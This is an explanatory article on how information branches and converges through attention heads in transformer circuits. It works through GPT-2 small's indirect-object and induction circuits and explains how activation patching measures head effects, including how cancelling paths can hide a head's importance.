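# Branching and convergence of information flow in transformer circuits

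## How attention heads write to and read from each other

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, and attention heads in each layer move information between token positions. One head's output can feed several heads in later layers, and the results can be combined further on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour, trace where information splits and recombines to explain how a model reaches a particular answer.

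Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, few enough for a researcher to examine every head. Head 7.9 means head 9 of layer 7, counting both from zero.

### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer then holds two kinds of component: the attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component computes a vector and adds it to a running total at its position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and most of the vocabulary below comes from their paper. After $L$ layers the stream at one position holds

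$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{k,h} + m_k\Big)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_{k,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of that layer's MLP. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last stream vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities.

Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation centres the vector and rescales it to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the rescaling into the neighbouring weights. The remaining scale factor multiplies everything in that reading, so contributions that pass through different layers are hard to compare directly.

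### What one head does

A head's work has two separable parts: choosing where to attend, and copying something from there. For the first part, the head multiplies the stream at the current position $i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$, and the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a key matrix $W_K$. The dot product of query and key gives an attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

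Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small. A softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. For the second part, a value matrix $W_V$ extracts a 64-number vector from each position, the head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream:

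$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The query-key (QK) matrix determines where information comes from, and the output-value (OV) matrix determines what the head copies and in what form. Both matrices are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64. A head therefore writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional residual stream.

### Virtual weights

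A head adds its output vector to the residual stream, and nothing in the vector specifies which components will read it. The vector stays in the stream unless a later component writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and heads do this. Every later component at that position can read the vector, and later heads can carry it to other positions. Reading the vector does not remove it, so two readers each have access to all of it, which makes "splitting" a slightly misleading word for what happens.

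Whether a reader picks up a writer's output depends on how much the reader's input matrix $W_I$ overlaps with the writer's output matrix $W_O$. Because the stream is a sum and the reader's first step is a matrix multiplication, the writer contributes $W_I W_O r$ to the reader's input, where $r$ is the writer's result before it is multiplied by $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I W_O$ a virtual weight. It acts like a direct connection between two components that may be many layers apart.

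For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream holds $(1, 4)$ at some position. A writer with the result $r = 3$ and the output matrix $\binom{1}{0}$ adds $(3, 0)$, so the stream then holds $(4, 4)$.

- Reader A has the input matrix $(2 \;\; 0)$. Its virtual weight with the writer is $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 2$. It reads 8, and 6 of that comes from the writer.
- Reader B has the input matrix $(0 \;\; 1)$, so its virtual weight with the writer is 0. It reads 4, exactly what it would have read if the writer had stayed silent.
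- Reader C has the input matrix $(1 \;\; 1)$ and a virtual weight of 1. It also reads 8, but only 3 of that comes from the writer.

A and C receive the same number with different origins, so the size of a reader's input does not reveal its source.

In a real model, the overlap is rarely all or nothing. Heads are narrow compared with the stream and could easily use separate parts of it, but they share it with MLP layers, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore measure overlap on a scale. They take the Frobenius norm of the product of two matrices (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divide it by the norm of each matrix. This score was useful in their toy models. In GPT-2 small, however, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that pairs of heads already known to interact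 did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The overlap became clear only when they broke the matrices into single directions, because the signals between these heads occupied just one or two dimensions. Even a clear overlap shows only that a signal could pass between two heads, and whether one does on a given input depends on what the earlier head writes to the stream.

Some newer models use attention residuals, in which each layer takes a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, $\sum_i \alpha_{l,i} v_i$, instead of giving every output the weight 1 as the plain stream does. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that layer $l$ computes the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ by comparing its own learned query with each earlier output $v_i$. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the earlier outputs as "individually addressable". The reader still does the selecting, so a writer still can't choose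 which layers read its output, but the virtual weight now includes a factor that varies from token to token. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a less resource-intensive variant that first sums the outputs within blocks of layers, so all writers in a finished block share one factor.

### Query, key and value composition

A head has three input matrices, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways. Merullo and colleagues studied an example of each in GPT-2 small.

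In **query composition**, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query and changes which tokens the later head attends to. For example, when the model has to choose between two names in a sentence, head 7.9's output makes head 9.9 attend less to the name that has already appeared twice.

In **key composition**, an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys and changes which positions match its query. The standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. An earlier "previous token" head records at each position which token came just before it. When the current token is "Durs", the induction head's query matches the key at the position after the previous "Durs", and the head copies the token there, perhaps "ley".

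In **value composition**, an earlier head's output changes what a later head copies but not where it attends. For example, head 3.0 detects repeated tokens, and its output feeds into the values of head 7.9.

One writer can reach the same reader by more than one of these routes. Take a first-layer head that writes $a_i$ at position $i$ and $a_j$ at position $j$, on top of the embeddings $x_i$ and $x_j$. Leaving out the constant scaling, a second-layer head computes the score

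$$(x_i + a_i)^\top W_{QK} (x_j + a_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j + a_i^\top W_{QK}x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}a_j + a_i^\top W_{QK}a_j$$

The second term is query composition and the third is key composition. The last term needs both, and there is no principled way to credit it to either side alone. Value composition also occurs, because the second head copies from $x_j + a_j$ as well.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, measured all three routes (query, key and value) from one attention head to another. The model had two layers with one head each, no MLPs and an eight-dimensional stream, and it learned only to pick the unrepeated name from short symbolic sequences. Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from one input of the second head at a time. Accuracy dropped by about 100% for the query, 93% for the value and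 27% for the key. These drops add up to far more than 100%, so they are not shares of the answer; the model needed the query and value routes together. The proportions may well be different in GPT-2, because this model was much simpler and was trained on only 60 possible sequences. Still, the result shows that "head A feeds head B" can be too coarse a description, which is why researchers often treat a head's query, key and value as separate inputs.

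### Circuits, paths and branch points

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or smaller units within them, and its edges represent information flow. Calling a subgraph a circuit means claiming that it produces a given behaviour. An **edge** connects one writer to one reader with no other component of the graph in between. It can skip many layers because the residual stream carries the writer's vector past them. A **path** is a chain of edges, for example from an embedding through head 3.0 and head 7.9 to the output.

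A **branch point** is a component whose output two or more readers use. The definition requires use because every head outside the last layer can reach many readers, and nearly every head would otherwise count. A **convergence point** is a component, or the model's output, where two or more paths meet.

Branching and convergence both occur even in the two-layer attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. One previous-token head in the first layer feeds several induction heads in the second layer through their keys, which makes it a branch point. Because of a bug in the code, their first chart of the connections showed no others of note. The corrected chart shows that two of the induction heads also read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens, so those two are convergence points.

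### Expanding a model into its paths

For a small attention-only model it is possible to write down every path. Take two layers with one head each, and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on some input. The model is then a product of matrices, one factor per layer. The identity matrix $I$ in each factor stands for the stream carrying on unchanged. With $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, $W_U$ for the unembedding, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the two heads' OV matrices, multiplying out gives

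$$W_U(I + W_2)(I + W_1)W_E = W_UW_E + W_UW_1W_E + W_UW_2W_E + W_UW_2W_1W_E$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same expansion. The first term is the direct path from embedding to output, which passes through no heads. The next two terms pass through one head each. The last passes through both heads and represents value composition, in which the two heads act as one "virtual attention head" whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. For instance, two previous-token heads in a row fetch information from two tokens back. The formula omits the attention patterns for brevity. Query and key composition occur in the computation of those patterns, so showing them requires a separate expansion of the attention scores, like the four-term one above.

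With 12 heads per layer, the two-layer model has 169 paths, of which 1 is direct, 24 pass through one head and 144 pass through two. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) worked out the general count in *Attention is not all you need*. A path either passes through one of the $H$ heads in a layer or skips the layer, so $L$ layers give $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths through exactly $l$ heads and $(H+1)^L$ altogether.

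| Layers (12 heads each) | Through one head | Through two heads | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 24 | 144 | 169 |
| 4 | 48 | 864 | 28,561 |
| 12 | 144 | 9,504 | about 23.3 trillion |

The last row has the dimensions of GPT-2 small, where each head lies on one-thirteenth of the paths, or about 1.8 trillion. This count excludes the query and key routes, as well as the MLPs, whose nonlinear step does not multiply out in this way.

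Most of these paths probably matter very little. Dong and colleagues proved, under a bound on the size of the weights, that a path's output rapidly approaches the same vector at every position as the path gets longer, so long paths carry little information that distinguishes one token from another. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns in their two-layer model, removed the two-head terms and found only a small effect on the model's loss, though they expected such terms to matter more in larger models. Nobody can check trillions of paths one by one, so investigators have to start from a particular behaviour and look for the few paths that affect it.

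### The logit difference

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". The usual measure of this behaviour is the **logit difference**, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here "John". If $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the two names' vectors in the unembedding matrix, the logit difference equals $(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})^\top x_L$. Since $x_L$ is a sum, the logit difference is too, and each component's direct contribution is the dot product of its output with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$, up to the scale factor from layer normalisation.

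The choice of wrong answer affects what the logit difference can detect. Adhikari also trained a one-layer model with two heads on the symbolic name task. One head wrote mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, which favours both names over the rest of the vocabulary. The other wrote mostly along their difference. The logit difference between the two names comes almost entirely from the second head, because raising both logits equally does not change it. If the wrong answer were a name that does not occur in the prompt, the first head would contribute to the logit difference as well.

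## Two mapped circuits that split and rejoin

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) mapped 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to solve this task and showed how they connect. In several places one head's output feeds a group of later heads, and in several others separate routes rejoin. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the field.

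### The indirect object task

Each sentence opens with a clause containing two names, and the main clause repeats one of them. The repeated name, here "John", is the subject. The other, "Mary", is the indirect object, which the model has to predict as the next word. The task can be solved by collecting the names, dropping any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with names drawn from a list of 100. They used both orders of the two names in the opening clause, so a model can't succeed by always picking the first one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

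A head produces an output at every token position, but in this circuit each head matters mainly at one of them. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these positions are the two occurrences of "John", the word "went" (because it follows the first "John") and the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

| Class | Heads | Matters at | Attends mainly to | Feeds |
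|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | queries of name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | output |
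| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | output, with the opposite sign |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | output, mainly when the name movers are missing |

### From the first "John" to the output

The first split happens at the first "John", where information about it takes two routes to the second "John". The shorter route takes one step, in which duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. The longer route takes two steps. Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 write information about "John" at the position of "went". Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 then attend from the second "John" to "went", because "went" follows an earlier "John". The previous-token heads' output enters the induction heads' keys, so this step is key composition.

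In ordinary text, an induction head would raise the logit of "went" as the next word. In this circuit, the later heads use the induction head's output as a pointer to where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the pointer works.

The two routes meet in the values of the four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject). On average, these heads put about half of their attention from "to" on the second "John", and they move information from there to the end of the sentence. Their output then enters the queries of name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and makes them attend less to "John". This output contains separable signals about the name itself and about its earlier position, and the position signal has the larger effect.

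With "John" suppressed, the name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

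The output is the last convergence point. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", while negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 lower it. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the model's loss when the prediction is wrong.

The four S-inhibition heads are the narrowest part of the circuit, since everything the earlier heads detect has to pass through them to affect the name movers. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit on its own, its logit difference was about 3.1. Without these heads, it fell to 0.24.

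The keys of the S-inhibition heads help determine how strongly those heads attend to the second "John". Heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 help the model by acting through these keys. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clean than those of the other induction and duplicate-token heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also appear to affect the keys, but in a way that lowers the logit difference, even though they raise it through the values of the same S-inhibition heads.

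The other complication is at the end of the circuit, where Wang and colleagues measured the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers but reported no matching measurement for the negative or backup heads. The negative heads attend to the same name as the name movers, but they may not read the same signal. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the queries of the one active negative head depend on a mostly different set of heads from those that feed the name movers. The late heads also affect one another. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an automated search to find edges between the two negative heads of GPT-2 small.

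### Counting the paths

Suppose that every head in one class feeds every head in the next. Each previous-token head is then a branch point with two readers. Each induction head is a convergence point for two writers and a branch point with four readers. Each S-inhibition head combines four writers (two duplicate-token and two induction heads) and feeds three name movers. Leaving out the fuzzy, negative and backup heads, the number of paths from a previous-token head to the output is

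$$2 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 = 48$$

These 48 paths use only 27 edges in total, counting the three from the name movers to the output. The duplicate-token heads add $2 \times 4 \times 3 = 24$ paths but only eight edges, bringing the total to 72 paths over 35 edges. Cutting the edge from head 7.9 to head 9.9 would remove six of the 72 paths.

The true number is probably lower. To measure an edge, Wang and colleagues changed what one head sends directly to a later class of heads and recorded the effect on the logit difference. This shows that head 5.5, for example, affects the S-inhibition heads as a group, but not that it affects each of the four. Researchers often assume such full connections for convenience. When Conmy and colleagues rebuilt another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, they connected each member of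 one group to each member of the next and ended up with 262 edges.

The map also omits the MLPs. Wang and colleagues counted a connection between two heads as direct even if it ran through MLPs on the way, so some edges may include processing that the map doesn't show. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little damage, but removing all of those layers together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the wrong name got a higher logit than the right one.

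If the model relies on detecting duplicates, it should struggle when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues repeated the indirect object by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause about the gift. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra sentence about the subject had no such effect, so added length was not the cause. The result supports the claim that the model relies on duplication, but it provides little evidence about the individual edges. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

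### Induction heads and their many writers

Induction is the simpler of the two circuits, and researchers have tested its edges pair by pair. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small attention-only model with two layers of eight heads on sequences such as

A 0 B 1 A

The letters stand for images of handwritten characters, and the digits stand for labels. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the model has to look up the answer (here 0) in the sequence.

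The basic mechanism is key composition, as in the "Durs" example, with one head in each layer. The previous-token head records at the position of "0" that "A" came just before it. At the final "A", the induction head uses this record to find "0" and copy it to the output. Even this minimal version has a convergence point, because the induction head's keys depend on the previous-token head's output and its values depend on the label.

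The trained model had more heads than this mechanism requires. Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads in the first layer (heads 1, 2 and 5), and the strongest induction heads in the second layer were heads 3, 1 and 2. To test each pair, they switched off every other head in both layers. They kept the second-layer values as they were in the intact model, so that the first-layer head could affect only where the induction head attended. Guessing between the two labels in the sequence gives 50% accuracy, and these pairs did better:

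| Previous-token head (first layer) | Induction head 1 | Induction head 2 | Induction head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | no | no | yes |
| Head 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Head 5 | yes | no | yes |

Previous-token head 2 is a branch point with three readers, and induction head 3 is a convergence point for three writers. The connection between these two heads was the strongest, with 90% accuracy on its own. Singh and colleagues call the wiring "many-to-many", though only six of the nine possible pairs worked. If the IOI circuit is also missing a few edges, its count of 48 paths falls quickly, because each edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover is part of four paths.

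Removal tests alone would have given a different map. When Singh and colleagues switched off one previous-token head at a time, only head 2 seemed to matter much. Heads 1 and 5 could each bring at least one strong induction head above chance on their own, but they looked unimportant in this test because the remaining heads compensated for their loss.

The other five first-layer heads also mattered, through a different input. Singh and colleagues switched off each group of first-layer heads twice, once while holding the second layer's attention patterns at their normal values and once while holding its value vectors at theirs.

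| First-layer heads switched off | Accuracy with attention patterns held | Accuracy with value vectors held |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| Other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads therefore mainly affect where the induction heads attend, while the other five heads mainly affect what the induction heads copy. Both groups feed into the same induction heads, but through different inputs. The basic account of induction leaves out the second group, and a map with a single edge per pair of heads wouldn't show that the two groups use different inputs.

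The model doesn't need all these connections to learn the task. Singh and colleagues also trained versions with only one active head in the second layer, and all of them learned it, but more slowly. A model this small, trained on artificial data, may not indicate how many edges a language model has, but it shows that a network can develop parallel connections simply because they help it learn faster.

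### The same heads in another task

The components that read a head's output can also change with the task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 medium, with minor differences, then examined a task about coloured objects. After one worked example, the prompt states that a table holds "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and the model must give the pencil's colour.

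Of the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. The two tasks share their first and last steps. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that a word such as "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a word to the output. Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much. Only three of the 18 components that GPT-2 medium uses to complete year ranges also belong to its IOI circuit.

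The middle of the circuit differs between the two tasks. In the IOI task, the duplicate signal goes to inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, it goes to "content gatherer" heads, which steer the mover heads towards the right object. The early heads are thus branch points, and the prompt determines which later heads make important use of their output.

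The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly harm the result. GPT-2 medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%. When they also did this to the negative name mover, accuracy reached 93.7%. The movers' attention to the wrong colours fell, as expected from the IOI circuit.

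This is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works even in a task where the model normally gets no benefit from it. A circuit found on one set of prompts can therefore include edges that are present but unhelpful on another. The result is not a fair test of the model's ability, because the researchers supplied the heads with information about which answers were wrong.

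Heads called negative name movers can play different roles in different models. In GPT-2 small, these heads work against the right answer, but in GPT-2 medium, the corresponding head attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit, which makes it the most important single contributor to the right answer.

### The same task in other models

The differences are larger between models from different developers. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the IOI task on three models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Xu selected heads whose attention patterns matched the classes from GPT-2 small, replaced each group's output with its average, and recorded the change in how often the right name was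 the top prediction.

| Model | Accuracy before removal | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | S-inhibition heads | Name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 points | −1 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | +1 | −18 |

A different class of heads mattered most in each model. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed the top prediction but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so their role would not have shown up in accuracy alone.

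The table is limited evidence about wiring because Xu removed groups of heads without tracing the edges between them, and a group with substitutes can look useless when it is removed alone. In Pythia, for example, removing the name movers improved performance slightly and removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33 points, but removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model favor the wrong name on average.

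Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time and concludes that the model cannot solve the task. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured on very similar sentences. The problem may be limited to GPT-2 small, since all three larger models in Xu's tests preferred the right name at least 99.6% of the time, but the discrepancy is still a reason to want a replication.

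The connections also change during training. *Detection Without Suppression* follows the IOI task through 15 training runs in two families of models. Accuracy fell below chance partway through and then recovered. During the dip, replacing the repeated name with a new one raised the logit difference by 0.94. After the recovery, the same replacement lowered it by 4.13. The repetition affected the output in both periods, but during the dip it pushed the model towards the wrong name. By the end, the S-inhibition heads contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers did.

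The task itself also doesn't require a chain of heads. The one-layer model that Adhikari trained on symbolic sequences always picked the unrepeated name, using two heads that can't read each other's output because they are in the same layer. With only one head, the model split its prediction about evenly between the two names. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2 small may use a longer chain because it was trained on many tasks at once, though a task this small may also allow shortcuts that would fail on real text.

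## Measuring a head's total effect by activation patching

When researchers start studying a new behaviour in GPT-2 small, they don't know which of its 144 heads matter. They usually begin with **activation patching**. They run the model on one prompt, replace a single head's output with its output from another prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. Because the model recomputes everything after that head, this change is the head's **total effect** through all routes to the output.

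### The procedure

1. Choose a clean input that shows the behaviour and a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information. For the IOI task, the clean input can be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted input can have "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer.
2. Choose a metric, such as the logit difference, and keep it as "Mary" minus "John" on both inputs.
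3. Run the model on the clean input and store (cache) every head's output.
4. Run the model on the corrupted input and record the metric.
5. Run the corrupted input again, but overwrite one head's output with its stored clean value. Let all later components compute as usual.
6. Divide the change in the metric by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

With the logit difference (LD) as the metric, the last step gives the normalised effect of head $h$:

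$$E(h) = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this form. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean input, −3.5 on the corrupted input and −2.1 after the patch, the score is $1.4/7 = 0.2$. A head that works against the right answer gets a negative score.

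A patch can change the output for reasons that have little to do with the proposed mechanism, so it needs controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two, and the original patch must have a larger effect than either. The first control patches an equal number of random heads from outside the candidate circuit. The second takes the activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from content that does not depend on the particular tokens.

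A sweep over GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, or 2,016 if each head is patched at each of the example's 14 tokens. Sweeps become impractical with larger models and smaller components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. Researchers therefore often screen components with gradient approximations first.

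### What to put in place of the head's output

The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Wang and colleagues used an average instead. Averaging a head's output over a set of prompts removes whatever varies between them and keeps whatever they share. An average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every sentence. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They did this separately for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

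A third option is to add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens and take the replacement from that run. This needs no second prompt, but the noise can disrupt more than the information of interest. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping the second name on 500 IOI prompts. After a swap, the name movers behaved as they do on clean prompts, with the two names' roles exchanged. Under noise, they split their attention, 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although that head helps on clean prompts.

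For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda recommend using a matched prompt where one is available. The model then produces the patched activations on ordinary text, and anything the two prompts have in common stays fixed. Writing pairs whose tokens line up takes work, but some benchmarks now supply them. For example, the benchmark behind the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) includes a fixed counterfactual input for every sample.

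### Logit difference, probability or KL divergence

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference as the metric, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also trust it most when metrics disagree. The logit difference is unaffected by heads that raise both names' logits equally, and it is close to a sum of the components' contributions. Probability is not close to such a sum, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

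Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide negative heads. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower threshold at about −0.027. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected by this metric, though the logit difference picked it up.

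The logit difference also has a weakness, because it can rise when the right answer's logit rises or when the wrong answer's falls. In the example above, a patch that only removed the model's preference between the two names would move the logit difference from −3.5 to 0 and score 0.5, without supplying any information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the patch. It is never negative, so gains on some prompts can't offset losses on others. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for this reason. But it also picks up changes unrelated to the choice between "Mary" and "John".

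### Positions and direction

Patching a head at all positions takes one run and tests whether the head matters anywhere in the prompt, while patching one position at a time shows where it matters. The IOI heads each matter mainly at one position, so the two measurements should mostly agree for them. But a head that helps at one position and hurts at another can look unimportant when patched at both together. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) illustrates a similar problem with edge scores, where the edge with the highest score at any single position ranks last once scores are summed over positions.

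The procedure above is **denoising**, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. It tests whether the clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour. **Noising** puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean one. The matching score is the share of the gap that the patch destroys:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

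The two scores can differ, particularly where several paths meet. Denoising a head also restores whatever earlier heads contributed to its clean output. In Zhang and Nanda's test, the S-inhibition heads could restore the full logit difference even though the duplicate-token and induction heads before them still had corrupted outputs. This does not show that the earlier heads are unimportant, because the restored values already included their contributions.

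### The net effect at a branch point

Kramár and colleagues define the effect of noising a component in the notation of causal inference, where $do(h \leftarrow v)$ means setting $h$ to the value $v$. For a clean input $x$, a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$ and a metric $m$ on the output of model $M$,

$$I(h) = m\big(M(x \mid do(h \leftarrow h(\tilde{x})))\big) - m\big(M(x)\big)$$

$I(h)$ measures the net effect of patching $h$, without separating the contributions of individual paths. Every component that reads $h$ receives the new value, and all later components respond to the resulting changes.

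Suppose a head contributes +3.0 to the logit difference through reader A and −2.5 through reader B. The logit difference is 4.0 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and corrupting the head removes both contributions in full. Noising the head gives

$$4.0 - 3.0 + 2.5 = 3.5$$

The head's total effect is therefore 0.5 in size, or 12.5% of the gap. A head with a single path worth 0.6 would rank above it. But corrupting only the path through A would lower the logit difference to 1.0, and corrupting only the path through B would raise it to 6.5. A sweep of total effects could easily discard this head, even though it may be one of the most influential in the model.

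Cancellation of about this size occurs in real models. Kramár and colleagues studied neurons in Pythia-12B as the model named the country for a given city. For two of the neurons, the effect along the direct path to the output was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the other paths must have cancelled more than 80% and 90% of it. These two were extreme cases, among the worst misses of a gradient method that handles cancellation poorly. The median ratio among all neurons with a direct path was 0.77. The cancellation also tended to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so testing several pairs can reveal some of these components.

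In the IOI circuit, duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 have opposing branches. They improve performance through the values of the S-inhibition heads and reduce it through the keys. Zhang and Nanda detected neither head when they swapped the second name. The opposing branches may partly explain this, but so may the induction heads, which supply similar information by another route. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring effects along single paths, since the total effect cannot distinguish them.

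The arithmetic in the example also assumes that contributions add up. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this for pairs of S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. They replaced a name mover's output with a fixed value, once with the S-inhibition head clean and once with it changed, and compared the two effects on the logit difference. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, but the largest change in a typical run was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes in all eight sentence templates.

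This supports adding the two heads' contributions at the output, but it does not show that their ordinary patching scores are additive. Patching an S-inhibition head normally changes where the name mover attends, and Kadu and colleagues prevented that by fixing the name mover's output.

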